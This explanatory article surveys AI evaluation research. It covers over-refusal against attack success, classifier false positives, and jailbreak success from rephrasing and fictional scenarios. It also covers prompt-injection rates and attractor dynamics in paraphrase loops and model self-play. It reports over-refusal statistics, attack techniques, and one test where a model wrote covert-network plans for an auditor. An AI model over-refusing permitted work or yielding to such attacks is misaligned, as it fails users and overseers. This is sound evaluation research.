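A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, so researchers also need to measure over-refusal, the rate at which a model refuses harmless requests. The harmful and harmless requests should cover similar subjects, because it is easier for a model to distinguish a request for malware from a request for a cake recipe than to distinguish an attack on someone else's website from an authorised security test.

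Anthropic's coding test includes 61 harmful requests and 61 permitted security requests. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of the harmful requests and helped with 98.9% of the permitted ones. The previous version, Haiku 4.5, refused 66.6% and helped with 88.7%. A model can therefore refuse more harmful requests without refusing more permitted ones. OpenAI makes a similar claim for GPT-6 Astra, based on its own tests.

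Models that are equally good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones can still face a trade-off between refusing the former and helping with the latter. If two such models can only guess a user's intention, the more cautious one will refuse more requests of both kinds. According to Anthropic, Opus 5.5 helped with harmless and ambiguous security tasks more often than any other model in its comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. It refused 81.0% of the harmful coding requests, compared with 88.5% for Mythos 5.1.

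Developers can also adjust the trade-off outside the model. Many products use a classifier that scores each request for risk and blocks those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks and more legitimate work. Anthropic temporarily set a wider safety margin for Opus 5.5's cyber safeguards while it works on reducing false positives. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes one model sold with two levels of safeguards. Fable blocks some work in biology and cybersecurity that approved users of Mythos can do. A refusal rate for the model alone therefore doesn't show how often the product blocks its users.

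Even a small false-positive rate can affect many people, because most requests are harmless. Suppose 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of them while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. It would block 950 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones, so more than 90% of the blocked requests would be harmless.

### Does robustness to rewording predict robustness to attack?

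A model that often stops refusing a request after ordinary rewording is probably easy to attack, since an attacker can use the same rewordings. Stable refusals under such rewording are much weaker evidence of safety, because ordinary users do not search for the model's weakest point and their rewordings cover only a small part of what an attacker can try.

Results from Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this gap. The Qwen3 judge scored repeated rephrasing as successful on none of the requests to Llama 2 and 4% of those to Qwen3-8B, and fictional scenarios as successful on 30% and 50%, respectively. The study used rephrasing as an attack, so the comparison does not measure robustness to ordinary users' wording.

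Anthropic's figures show that a model's refusal rate is also a poor guide to its resistance to prompt injection. Haiku 5.5 refused slightly more of the harmful coding requests than Opus 5.5 did, but a prompt injection had a 7.1% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts against Haiku, compared with 1.0% against Opus.

A direct test would give many models the same harmful requests. Researchers could measure how often neutral rewording changes each model's refusals, subtract how often they change when the same prompt is repeated, and then run adaptive attacks with several limits on the number of attempts. If the models that were steadiest under rewording also resisted the attacks best, even among models with similar refusal rates, the rewording test could help identify vulnerable models with less work. It would not replace the attacks, because a model could do well on average and still have one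 weakness that an attacker can find.

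## What an attractor is, and the evidence from paraphrase loops

The word "attractor" comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems, which studies what happens when a rule acts repeatedly on its own result. Language model researchers use it in several ways. Some apply it to loops in which a model keeps rewriting its own text. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) applies it to the regions where conversations between models tend to end. Others apply it to patterns inside a single model. Evidence for one kind of attractor does not automatically support the others.

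### A numerical example

A dynamical system has a state, which describes it at one moment, and an update rule, which turns each state into the next. Suppose the state is a number x, and the update rule replaces x with x/2 + 1.

| Step | Start at 10 | Start at −6 | Start at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −6 | 2 |
| 1 | 6 | −2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.25 | 1.75 | 2 |

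The number 2 is a fixed point, a state that the update rule leaves unchanged. It is also an attractor, because each step halves the distance to 2. If someone changes the 2 to a 3, the next values are 2.5 and 2.25, so the disturbance fades. The basin of an attractor is the set of starting points that lead to it, which here includes every number.

Some fixed points do not attract. The rule that turns x into 2x − 2 also leaves 2 unchanged, but it doubles any other number's distance from 2 at each step, so 2.1 becomes 2.2 and then 2.4.

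A basin can also have an edge. If the rule is to square x, starting points between −1 and 1 approach 0, while 1.1 becomes 1.21, then 1.46, and keeps growing. The state therefore returns to 0 after a disturbance moves it to 0.9, but not after one moves it to 1.1.

An attractor can also be a cycle, a set of states that repeat in order. Suppose the rule is to halve x, then add 3 if x was below 3 before halving. The number 2 becomes 4, and 4 becomes 2. Starting from 10, the rule gives 5, 2.5, 4.25, 2.125 and 4.0625, and the sequence gets closer to alternating between 2 and 4.

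### States and update rules in a text loop

In a recursive loop, the state is the text carried from one step to the next, and the update rule includes both the model and the program that selects what to keep. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, separates the model from the program because the same model can behave differently under different programs. An attractor is therefore a property of the whole loop, not of the model alone. For example, one program might replace the old text with the model's latest output, while another adds each output to a growing transcript, so the opening text can remain in the model's input many steps later.

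Random sampling makes the definitions harder to apply, because a loop can leave any set of texts by chance. In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) treat a model with a limited context as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. They prove that if the model keeps generating for long enough, the probability of each state stops depending on the prompt. The same reasoning applies to a loop with a length limit on its text, as long as every output has some chance of appearing. (Software often excludes unlikely tokens, which can break this condition.) Such a loop can stay near one set of texts for a long time, but it cannot have two separate attractors that each hold it forever.

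The starting point can matter for a very long time. Zekri and colleagues trained a tiny model on a string of zeros and ones, with a context of only three digits. Its starting point stopped mattering after about 300 steps at a temperature of 1, but still mattered after a million steps at 0.2. A short experiment can also make a temporary stay look permanent. If a loop has a 1% chance of leaving a set of texts at each step, 86% of runs will still be there after 15 steps, but fewer than 1% will be after 500.

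Without random sampling, the loop must eventually cycle if each output replaces the last, the text has a maximum length, and the same input always gives the same output. Under these conditions, there are only finitely many possible texts, say N. After N steps, the loop has gone through N + 1 texts, including the starting text, so at least one has appeared twice. Everything after its second appearance repeats what followed the first. This argument works for any update rule that meets the conditions. It doesn't work if the text can grow without limit, or if rounding errors make the model's output vary at temperature zero.

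The length of the cycle and how soon the loop reaches it are much more informative. If the rule assigned each text a random successor, the first repeat would come after about 1.25√N steps on average. With 20-token texts and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, N is about 10⁹⁴, so the first repeat would take around 10⁴⁷ steps. A loop that repeats within 15 steps must therefore be much more likely to produce some texts than others. Researchers also need to see short cycles from many starting points, since one short cycle could be peculiar to a single text.

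### Five tests for an attractor

The definitions lead to five tests that researchers can run without looking inside the model.

| Test | What researchers do | What they should see if there is an attractor |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Start the loop from many different texts | The runs end in the same small set of texts |
| Persistence | Keep the loop running after it settles | It stays in that set |
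| Return | Make one small change to a settled text | The loop comes back |
| Threshold | Make the change larger and larger | Beyond some size, the loop leaves and stays away |
| Comparison with the stochastic floor | Run undisturbed copies of the same loop | Disturbed and undisturbed runs end differently more often than two undisturbed runs do |

The threshold test works only if some states lie outside the attractor's basin. With the rule x/2 + 1, no disturbance can push the loop out of the basin of 2, because every number is in it. Kaplanski points out that a loop can move after a disturbance and then return, so movement alone does not show that it has left an attractor.

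### Two-step cycles in successive paraphrasing

The clearest evidence of cycles in text comes from *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), in which models paraphrased a text, then paraphrased the result, and so on for 15 rounds. If Tₙ is the text after n rounds and P is the paraphrasing step, the loop is Tₙ₊₁ = P(Tₙ). The models tended to alternate between two versions, even though a sentence usually has a huge number of possible paraphrases.

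In one example, GPT-4o-mini rewrote a sentence about the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate. In round 7 the filibuster "serves as a safeguard", in round 8 it "acts as a protection", and in round 9 it "serves as a safeguard" again. The texts from rounds 7 and 9 are nearly identical, but round 9 has "a simple majority" where round 7 has "a majority".

The study used 1,000 English sentences and eight models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 with up to 72 billion parameters. Four of the models also paraphrased 400 Chinese sentences. In each round, the model produced ten candidates at a temperature of 0.6, and the program kept the most likely one.

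To detect cycles, Wang and colleagues used edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Their periodicity score compares each text with the one two rounds earlier:

τ = 1 − (1/(M − 2)) Σ d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂)

Here d is the edit distance, M is the number of rounds, and the sum runs from i = 3 to M. If texts two rounds apart differ by 0.2 on average, τ is 0.8. On the English sentences, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83, GPT-4o scored 0.81 and Llama 3 70B, which had a relatively weak cycle, scored 0.60.

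A high τ does not prove a two-step cycle, because a text that never changes would also score a perfect 1. The researchers found better evidence by comparing every round with every other round. Texts from even rounds resembled each other, and so did texts from odd rounds, but the two groups differed, which would not happen at a fixed point.

The cycle probably occurs because paraphrasing is reversible. If B is a good paraphrase of A, A is a good paraphrase of B, so a model that must change the wording of B can return to A. To test this, Wang and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to a model. At first, each text was hard to predict from its paraphrase, but after several rounds this was nearly as easy as predicting the paraphrase from the text. In a test on paragraphs, GPT-4o-mini's perplexity was 1.19, which corresponds to a typical probability of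 about 84% for each token.

Another experiment supports this explanation. The researchers showed the model the previous text as well as the current one and required the new paraphrase to differ from both. The loop then settled into a three-step cycle. The model could no longer return to the previous text, but it could return to the one before that. The researchers had changed what the program carried forward, so the length of the cycle depends on the program as well as the model.

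Wang and colleagues also found high τ scores, from 0.65 to 0.87, for polishing, simplifying, translating between English and Chinese, and switching between formal and informal style. The last two are weaker evidence because the instruction alternates. A text that goes from English to Chinese and back will look more like the version two rounds earlier than the version just before it, even if its English wording keeps changing.

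### What weakens the paraphrase cycle

The two-step pattern persisted when the program randomly picked one of four short instructions in each round, although these were close in meaning ("paraphrase", "rephrase", "rewrite" and "polish"). It also persisted when four models took turns, so the preferred wordings cannot be specific to one model. More demanding changes weakened the pattern, as measured by τ scores for paragraphs.

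| Change to the loop | τ without the change | τ with the change |
|---|---|---|
| A long instruction asking for varied words and sentence structures | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Synonyms in 5% of the text after every round | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Random insertions and deletions in 5% of the text after every round | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Swapped words in 5% of the text after every round | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Even with the long instruction, texts two rounds apart differed by only 0.33 on average, compared with 0.68 for a direct paraphrase.

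Raising GPT-4o-mini's temperature from 0.6 to 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5 made the texts differ more, but the cycle remained visible. Settings above 1.5 produced nonsense. The cycle may have persisted partly because the program normally kept the most likely of ten candidates, which discarded much of the variety that a higher temperature creates. When the program picked a candidate at random instead, the cycle became weaker. Ordinary chatbots produce one answer without this selection, so their cycles may also be weaker.

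These results only partly satisfy the five tests. The cycles appeared from many starting texts, but each text led to its own cycle, as expected when a paraphrase should keep the text's meaning. A full convergence test would start with many wordings of the same sentence and check whether they all ended in the same pair. The persistence test lasted only 15 rounds. In the experiments with edits, the researchers disturbed the text after every round, so they did not show whether the loop would return to its original cycle after a single change. They also did not look for a threshold or report how often two undisturbed runs from the same sentence reached the same cycle. The models are from 2024 or earlier, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that other models may behave differently.

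### Rewriting and negating a sentence

The instruction can also determine whether a loop settles. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) ran two loops with the same 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and the same opening sentence, about how music connects people across cultures and generations. One loop's instruction was to make the sentence slightly more natural without changing its meaning, and the other's was to summarise it and then negate its main idea in an abstract way. Each loop ran once, for 50 rounds at a temperature of 0.8.

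Tacheny compared the texts with embeddings, using a similarity scale adjusted to match human judgements. He counted a run of texts as a cluster if each was at least 0.8 similar to the one before and all stayed within a set distance of their average, allowing up to two exceptions in a row. He called the centre of each cluster an attractor.

| | Rewriting | Summarising and negating |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the previous text | 0.82 to 0.95 | Mostly 0.2 to 0.6 |
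| Similarity to the opening sentence | About 0.75 after the first rounds | Mostly below 0.2 |
| Clusters | One to five, depending on the distance allowed | None |
| Tacheny's classification | Contractive (settles in one region) | Exploratory (keeps moving) |

The rewriting loop stayed on the subject of music, but this is weak evidence of an attractor, since the instruction was to preserve the meaning. With the widest distance setting, a single cluster covered the entire run, including the opening sentence, so the loop had not approached the cluster from outside. With the middle setting, the loop moved from one cluster to another around round 20. The meaning also drifted, and by round 50 the sentence described a shared emotional experience and no longer mentioned generations.

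The full transcript of the negation loop does not fit the label "exploratory". By round 7 the subject had changed from music to the nature of reality, and it did not change again. From round 20 to round 50, every even-numbered text describes reality as fluid, subjective or chaotic, and every odd-numbered text describes it as fixed or orderly. Some sentences almost repeat. For example, round 14 reads "Reality is a unified, objective truth that exists independently of human perception", and round 35 differs by only a few words.

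Tacheny has a category for loops that alternate between regions, but reports that neither loop belongs in it. His cluster rule could not have detected such a cycle, because it requires neighbouring texts to be similar and a negation makes them opposites. Comparing texts two rounds apart, as in the paraphrase study, might have revealed the alternation. The instruction to negate explains why the texts alternate, but not why the loop settled on the nature of reality. More runs from other opening sentences would show whether this subject attracts the loop or came up by chance.

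The kind of attractor researchers find also depends on the measure they use. If a loop alternates between two paraphrases, edit distance shows a two-step cycle, while embeddings may show a single cluster because the meaning hardly changes. The two studies' different descriptions of rewriting are therefore compatible. Tacheny's experiment shows that one model can behave very differently under two instructions, but he acknowledges that it covers only one model, one type of embedding and two deliberately extreme instructions.

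### Attractors between a model's layers

In *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, Chytas and Singh (2026) make a different claim, about what happens inside a model as it processes a single prompt. Each layer of a model transforms the activations from the layer before. Chytas and Singh propose that the layers act like repeated applications of a contractive rule, one that brings any two states closer together, and that prompts about the same concept end up near a shared attractor.

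They offer three kinds of evidence, mostly from Llama 3.1 8B:

- **Clustering.** Questions about Harry Potter, Narnia, Star Wars and *The Lord of the Rings* formed four separate groups at layer 24, although the questions in each group had few words in common.
- **A fitted rule.** A repeated rule of the form V → MV + t roughly reproduced the change from the first activations to those at layer 24. This is the same form as x/2 + 1, with a list of activations V in place of x, a matrix M in place of 1/2, and a list t in place of 1.
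- **Steering.** Subtracting the average activations for toxic comments at one layer reduced the toxicity of a model's output from 71.6 to 37.7 on the study's scale.

None of this establishes that the layers have attractors in the mathematical sense. Each "attractor" is the average of a concept's activations at the layer that best separates the concepts, and any model that distinguishes between topics could produce activations that group by concept. The fitted rule is also a weak test because each concept has its own M and t. If M is zero and t is the average of a group, the rule sends every prompt to the centre of the group in one step. A contractive rule can therefore fit any tight group, however the layers produced it. The layers also have different parameters, so the model does not apply one rule repeatedly. The steering result shows that the average activations can influence the output,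 but not that the model returns to them after a disturbance.

Even if the layers did have attractors, conversations might not. Chytas and Singh did not feed the model's outputs back to it as new prompts to see whether they settled. A conversation could move from Harry Potter to Star Wars to programming without settling, even if the activations for each subject formed a tight group.

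## Conversations between language models

In self-play, two copies of a model talk to each other without a human, and each reply becomes part of the other copy's next prompt. This is a recursive loop like successive paraphrasing, but the transcript grows with each turn and the models aren't instructed to preserve the meaning. Most claims that models have attractor states come from these conversations.

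### The "spiritual bliss" conversations

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes conversations between two instances of the model that began with minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of them, the instances soon discussed consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked and praised each other at length. By turn 30, most conversations had turned to themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or blank messages. One pair started by comparing their experiences as AI models and ended by exchanging "Namaste" and the stage direction "[Perfect stillness]".

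The 90% to 100% figure applies only to discussion of consciousness. The forum post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* gives a figure of about 100% for conversations that reached a spiritual ending, but Anthropic reports only that "most" did.

Anthropic also counted words and emoji in 200 conversations of 30 turns each.

| Word or emoji | Average uses per conversation | Conversations containing it | Most uses in one conversation |
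|---|---|---|---|
| "consciousness" | 95.7 | 100% | 553 |
| "dance" | 60.0 | 99% | 531 |
| "eternal" | 53.8 | 99.5% | 342 |
| Praying hands | 13.1 | 42.5% | 136 |
| Spiral | 15.0 | 16.5% | 2,725 |

The vocabulary was consistent, but the averages can mislead. The average of 15 spirals per conversation comes from 3,000 spirals across 200 conversations, and about 91% of them were in a single conversation. The counts also don't show when the words appeared or how each conversation ended.

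In automated safety tests that assigned Opus 4 a task or role, about 13% of conversations reached the same state within 50 turns. In one, where an auditor was trying to elicit dangerous behaviour, Opus 4 first wrote plans for a covert network and later wrote short lines about emptiness and a "gateless gate".

When the instances could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and expressed gratitude, but usually stopped before the spiritual stage. Reaching that stage therefore depends partly on a program that keeps prompting them for another message.

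In *Claude Finds God*, a 2025 interview about their experiments at Anthropic, Bowman and Fish describe how hard it was to get conversations between models to end in anything other than bliss. Bowman wrote prompts in the style of apocalyptic AI dialogues posted online, but they produced almost none of that behaviour, and the bliss ending kept appearing. Conversations about other subjects also tended to reach a natural stopping point, turn to gratitude and continue from there, although a prompt that steered the models elsewhere could prevent this. In very long runs, the tone went from manic to peaceful to almost empty, with many blank turns and then perhaps a single candle emoji.

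### Later Claude models

Later Claude models end their conversations differently. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarises the results in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which cover seven models with 200 conversations of 30 turns each. The table shows the endings it reports for five of the models.

| Model | Ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Bliss, with affirmations in capitals and infinity symbols | 32% |
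| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Exchanges of single emoji | About 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Circular discussion of being unable to end | 55% |

According to the summary, the bliss ending does not appear in the 4.5 generation or later. Consciousness was the most common topic for Sonnet 4 (about 72%) and Opus 4 (about 35%), while Opus 4.6 most often discussed whether its words were genuine or a performance. The 35% for Opus 4 need not contradict the earlier 90% to 100%, because the opening prompts differed and a conversation can touch on consciousness without having it as its main topic.

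A typical Mythos Preview conversation starts with doubts about the model's own experience and often moves on to joint writing, such as a sonnet about recursion. The instances then try to end the conversation with thanks and emoji, but the program keeps requesting replies. Having to continue a finished conversation could explain both the emoji exchanges and the circular farewells. Repeating these runs while giving the instances the option to leave would test this explanation.

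### Endings across developers and training stages

An informal catalogue from February 2026 describes 30-turn self-play conversations by models from several developers, started from five open-ended prompts. GPT-5.2 tended to design systems and protocols, Grok 4.1 Fast ended up writing invented words and exclamations, and Claude models wrote calm farewells. GPT-5.2 ended in a similar loop even when the first message asked for a conversation about climbing. When a system prompt banned its usual engineering talk, one conversation began normally but contained a branching decision procedure by turn 22.

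The compiler also tested OLMo, an open model whose developers publish versions from different points in its training. The table combines results from two OLMo models.

| Training stage | Typical content of the conversations |
|---|---|
| Early training on example answers | Repeated safety-policy bullet points |
| Later training on example answers | Two messages alternating word for word, from all five prompts |
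| Training on preferences between answers | Varied, including programming tutorials and fantasy stories |
| Early reinforcement learning | Varied, including physics and biology |
| Late reinforcement learning | Calm, spiritual language from four of the five prompts |

The endings changed with further training, but in no consistent direction. Most results rest on only five conversations. Even if all five end the same way, the true rate could be as low as 55%, since 0.55⁵ is about 5%. The prompts were also similar, with phrases such as "Go wherever feels right", and readers suggested that this relaxed tone might encourage spiritual or very positive replies.

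Readers found two more problems in the transcripts. The system prompt was supposed to be "You are a helpful assistant", but the Claude Opus 4.5 instances immediately wrote as if they knew they were two AI systems, so that run may have used a different prompt. In another Opus 4.5 conversation, one instance claimed to have been a human all along. This looked like a new kind of ending, but the message began with the label that marks the user's turn in Anthropic's chat format. The model may have treated the conversation as finished and started writing the next speaker's part. The compiler had seen this claim only once, and the conversation had not settled, since the other instance replied with a question.

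Readers' tests of GPT-4o suggest that how a conversation starts can greatly affect its content. In one reader's test, most of about 30 ordinary conversations ended in repeated bullet points about technology. Another reader reported mystical language in a conversation with a persona that already wrote that way.

### Debates in self-play and mixed pairs

Ko and Geiping ran a more systematic experiment with debates on 20 topics, including zoos, the death penalty and free college. They gave each speaker a side and arguments for it, opened with a neutral message and let the debate run for 20 turns. The two speakers were the same model in self-play and different models in mixed play.

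The number of models varies within the paper. The abstract gives seven, the number in the mixed pairs. The self-play tables have eight because they add Claude Opus 4.5, which ran for only 10 turns to save money. The methods section lists ten, including two versions each of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3.5, but the main tables have only one row for each of those families. The paper reports 17 mixed pairs, but the Grok and Qwen pair appears twice, so it covers 16 of the 21 possible pairs.

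To compare the debates, Ko and Geiping converted each reply into an embedding of 384 numbers and subtracted the average embedding for its topic. In plots of the self-play debates, the models started close together and gradually separated into different regions. They also separated when both speakers had the neutral role of "discussant", so the assigned sides do not explain the separation. Selected models also ended in similar regions when the researchers repeated their debates with three random seeds.

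### Why the separation score cannot fail

Ko and Geiping's main evidence for separate "basins" is that every model scores above 1 on a separation score. The score is the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of its nearest rival, divided by the model's own spread. The spread W is the average squared distance of a model's endpoints from their centre μ. For endpoints a from model A and b from model B:

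average of ‖a − b‖² = W(A) + W(B) + ‖μ_A − μ_B‖²

The other terms vanish because the deviations from each centre average to zero. Dividing by W(A) gives:

score = 1 + (W(B) + ‖μ_A − μ_B‖²)/W(A)

The score is always at least 1, so a score above 1 proves nothing. Two models with identical endpoints would score 2, and four of the eight models score below 2.

The paper's appendix has two other useful measures. The centre-based score compares the rival's endpoints with the model's centre, and always equals the main score minus 1. The F-ratio divides the variation between all the models' centres by one model's spread. The centre-based score includes the rival's spread, so the last column below leaves that out and gives only the squared distance between the two centres divided by W(A).

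| Model | Main score | Centre-based score | F-ratio | Centre distance only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 4.08 | 3.08 | 4.10 | 1.09 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | 1.39 | 2.14 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku | 2.31 | 1.31 | 0.98 | 1.07 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 1.05 | 2.06 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus | 1.84 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.32 |
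| Nemotron | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.31 |

Four models had a centre-based score below 1. On average, Gemini Flash's endpoints were closer to each of these models' centres than that model's own endpoints were. Only Gemini Flash and Claude Haiku had a distance to their rival's centre greater than their own spread. The F-ratio was also below 1 for five of the eight models.

Despite these low values, the models' average endpoints clearly differ. If the models did not differ, averaging over 20 topics would leave a variation between centres of only about 0.015, assuming the topics vary independently, but the variation is 0.29. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two groups can also be easy to tell apart even when each is wider than the gap between their centres. A better test would be whether a program could identify the model from its final reply on a topic the program had not seen.

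Another measure compares how widely a model's replies differ across topics at the first and last turns. An attractor should reduce this spread, but it grew for five of the eight models. This result is hard to interpret because the measure subtracts each topic's average. Suppose two topics have averages of 1 and 5 on a line, and a model ends both debates with the same text, at 3. Subtraction moves the endpoints to 2 and −2, so perfect convergence looks like divergence. Six models also have exactly the same spread at the first turn, which suggests that the baseline is the scripted opening message and not a reply.

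### How models affect each other

To measure influence in mixed pairs, Ko and Geiping drew a line from each model's self-play endpoint to its partner's. A model's "pull" is how far it moved along this line, from 0 (no movement) to 1 (all the way to its partner's endpoint). Claude Haiku had the lowest average pull, at 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano had the highest, at 0.67. Ko and Geiping conclude that Haiku resists its partners while nano is especially malleable, but nano had only one partner, GPT-4o mini.

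The table lists five pairs of models. The difference in pull is how much more one model moved towards its partner than the partner moved towards it. The last column shows how much closer together the two models' endpoints were than in self-play.

| Pair | Stronger influence | Difference in pull | Reduction in distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku and Nemotron | Claude Haiku | 0.54 | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku and GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku | 0.51 | 32.2% |
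| Claude Haiku and Qwen 3.5 | Unclear | 0.04 | 26.9% |
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-4o mini | 0.36 | 68.0% |
| Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash | Gemini Flash | 0.33 | −1.3% |

Ko and Geiping report that Haiku dominated all its partners, but the 95% interval for its result with Qwen runs from slightly negative to slightly positive. The direction of influence reversed in 7 of the 17 comparisons when they averaged each model's endpoints over all topics before comparing them.

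Random variation can also look like pull. If one self-play debate ends far from a model's usual endpoint, another run will probably end closer to it, and the formula counts part of that change as movement towards the partner. Let w_A and w_B be the variation between runs for the two models, and D² the squared distance between their usual endpoints. If neither model influences the other, the expected pull on A is roughly w_A/(w_A + w_B + D²). If w_A and w_B are 0.5 and D² is 1, this gives 0.25, close to Haiku's actual figure. A model with more variable replies would therefore seem more malleable. Measuring the pull between two self-play runs would show how much pull chance alone produces, but Ko and Geiping report no such baseline.

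The reduction in distance avoids this problem, since an ordinary rerun should not bring two models closer on average. The reduction averaged 23.6%, which is better evidence that partners affect each other, although two replies from the same conversation would share some content anyway. It was close to zero for Haiku and Nemotron, even though this pair had the largest difference in pull.

Ko and Geiping also had a judge model, GPT-OSS-20B, score the style of each message. Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than the other models did, and its partners did so more with Haiku than with copies of themselves. Debates also became friendlier. Although the speakers had started on opposite sides, agreement rose from 0.28 in the first three turns to 0.69 in the last three, on a scale from −1 to 1.

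### Explanations for the endings

Four explanations make different predictions, although more than one could be right.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Amplification of a small bias | The bias is faint in single replies and grows with each exchange |
| Trained persona | Endings differ between developers and change with training |
| Loss of outside input | A task, new information or a way to leave prevents the ending |
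| Reversion to pretrained habits | Endings resemble the model's loops before fine-tuning, and further training weakens them |

In *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander argues that self-play amplifies a model's tendencies. He compares it to asking ChatGPT to copy an image hundreds of times, with each copy adding a slight distortion until the original subject is gone. If each reply strengthened a tendency by 10%, the tendency would be about 17 times as strong after 30 replies. Bowman thinks this explanation is about right, while Kyle Fish is surprised that one particular tendency dominates so often.

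Clara Collier, one of the interviewers, objected that amplification should make conversations more and more manic, but they wind down to near silence. Amplification, like the rule 2x − 2, also pushes a process away from its starting point without giving it anywhere to settle, so something else must limit the growth. *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state* suggests that another property may be increasing, such as simplicity, because two speakers who agree have less left to discuss. This would explain the silence, and researchers could test it by checking whether messages become steadily shorter and more predictable. Ko and Geiping's questionnaires are also evidence against amplification as a general rule, because models in neutral discussions settled at different levels of support for a topic but did not become steadily more extreme.

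The trained persona could explain the direction of the change. Alexander suggests that training Claude to be kind, curious and open-minded produced a character who is "kind of a hippie", with a slight bias towards spiritual subjects. Differences between developers' models and between generations of Claude fit this explanation. However, the Claude models also differ in pretraining data and methods, and Bowman warns that comparing them is far from a controlled experiment.

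The lack of outside input best explains the near silence. Without a user, nobody brings a new problem or ends the conversation, so the models have to keep replying after they have finished. Opus 4's early exits support this, as does the lower rate of bliss endings when the models had assigned tasks. In the informal catalogue, one instance was sometimes asked to play a user. This kept a Grok conversation moving between American football, video games and recipes, but a Claude instance kept inventing ways to leave. Lack of input does not explain why one model ends with spiritual themes and another with engineering.

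The catalogue's compiler favours the explanation that a long conversation without a user is so unlike the model's chat training that the model goes back to repeating text, as it might have done before fine-tuning. OLMo's early repetition fits this explanation. But varied conversations gave way to calm, spiritual ones during reinforcement learning, so later training seems to have created that ending rather than failed to suppress an old habit. To test the idea properly, researchers would need to compare these endings with loops from the pretrained model.

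*'Spiritual bliss' attractor state* also considers whether models reach the bliss state because they prefer it. Opus 4 described the transcripts as positive and joyous when Anthropic showed them to it. The post questions whether this explains the behaviour, since a model could describe many other conversations in the same way. When Opus 4 could leave a conversation, it usually did so before the spiritual stage, which is hard to reconcile with a strong preference for reaching it.

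### Convergence and persistence

The bliss conversations partly pass the convergence test. Most of Opus 4's open-ended conversations reached similar themes, and so did some that began with unrelated tasks. But the open-ended prompts were variations on one invitation, so they cover a narrow range of starting points. The 13% rate in the task-based tests also depends on when the tests stopped. If each turn had the same small chance of starting the spiritual stage, half of those conversations would have reached it by about turn 250. But if most tasks keep the conversation on its subject, the rate might never rise much above 13%.

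The evidence for persistence is weaker. Bowman's description of very long runs suggests that the ecstatic stage is temporary, which would make near silence a better candidate for the attractor than bliss. But a model that receives only blank messages has little to respond to, so its silence may come from the latest input rather than a lasting tendency. Anthropic's counts cover only 30 turns and do not show how long each stage lasted.

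Ko and Geiping took their endpoints from a single final turn, so their results do not show whether the debates had stopped changing. Extending the same debates to 40 and 60 turns, and comparing the replies without subtracting topic averages, would show whether each model stays in its region or later moves out of it.

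## Pushing a settled loop off course

Similar endings are weak evidence of an attractor because they can come from a shared habit, such as closing formal letters with "Yours sincerely". A stricter test is to disturb a settled loop once, by a measured amount, and see whether it returns to its earlier pattern. The studies of paraphrase cycles and self-play did not include this test.

### Injecting text halfway through a run

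Kaplanski ran this test on loops of 30 steps. In the main version, GPT-4o-mini continued a short opening text at a temperature of 0.8, and the program added each output to the transcript before asking for more. The program kept only the latest 12,000 characters. The experiment had five stages:

1. He started the loop from 50 opening texts of five kinds (philosophical, practical, creative, reflective and emotional), with four runs of each text in every condition.
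2. At step 15, he added between 20 and 400 tokens to the disturbed runs. The added text came from late in another run with a different opening, so it resembled something the loop might have written itself.
3. At each step, he computed an embedding of the last 4,000 characters of the transcript, which covers six or seven outputs.
4. He reduced each embedding to ten numbers and used K-means, a standard clustering method, to sort them into 12 groups of similar texts.
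5. He compared the final group of each disturbed run with that of an undisturbed run from the same opening.

The groups differed more in style than in subject. They included sentimental stories, policy discussions, empathetic prose and technical tutorials.

Most but not all runs had probably settled by the time of the injection. In a separate set of 1,350 undisturbed runs, a simple classifier predicted from the text at step 10 which group each run would spend most of its last 12 steps in. It was right for 80% of runs, or 73% when tested on a kind of opening it had not been trained on.

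### Four measures of a switch

Kaplanski separates four outcomes that a single "switching rate" would mix together.

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Raw switching | The disturbed run ends in a different group from its undisturbed twin |
| Net switching | Raw switching minus the stochastic floor, the rate at which two undisturbed runs end in different groups |
| Lasting departure | The run changes group at the injection and ends outside its original group |
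| Staying in the new group | The run changes group at the injection and ends in the group it jumped to |

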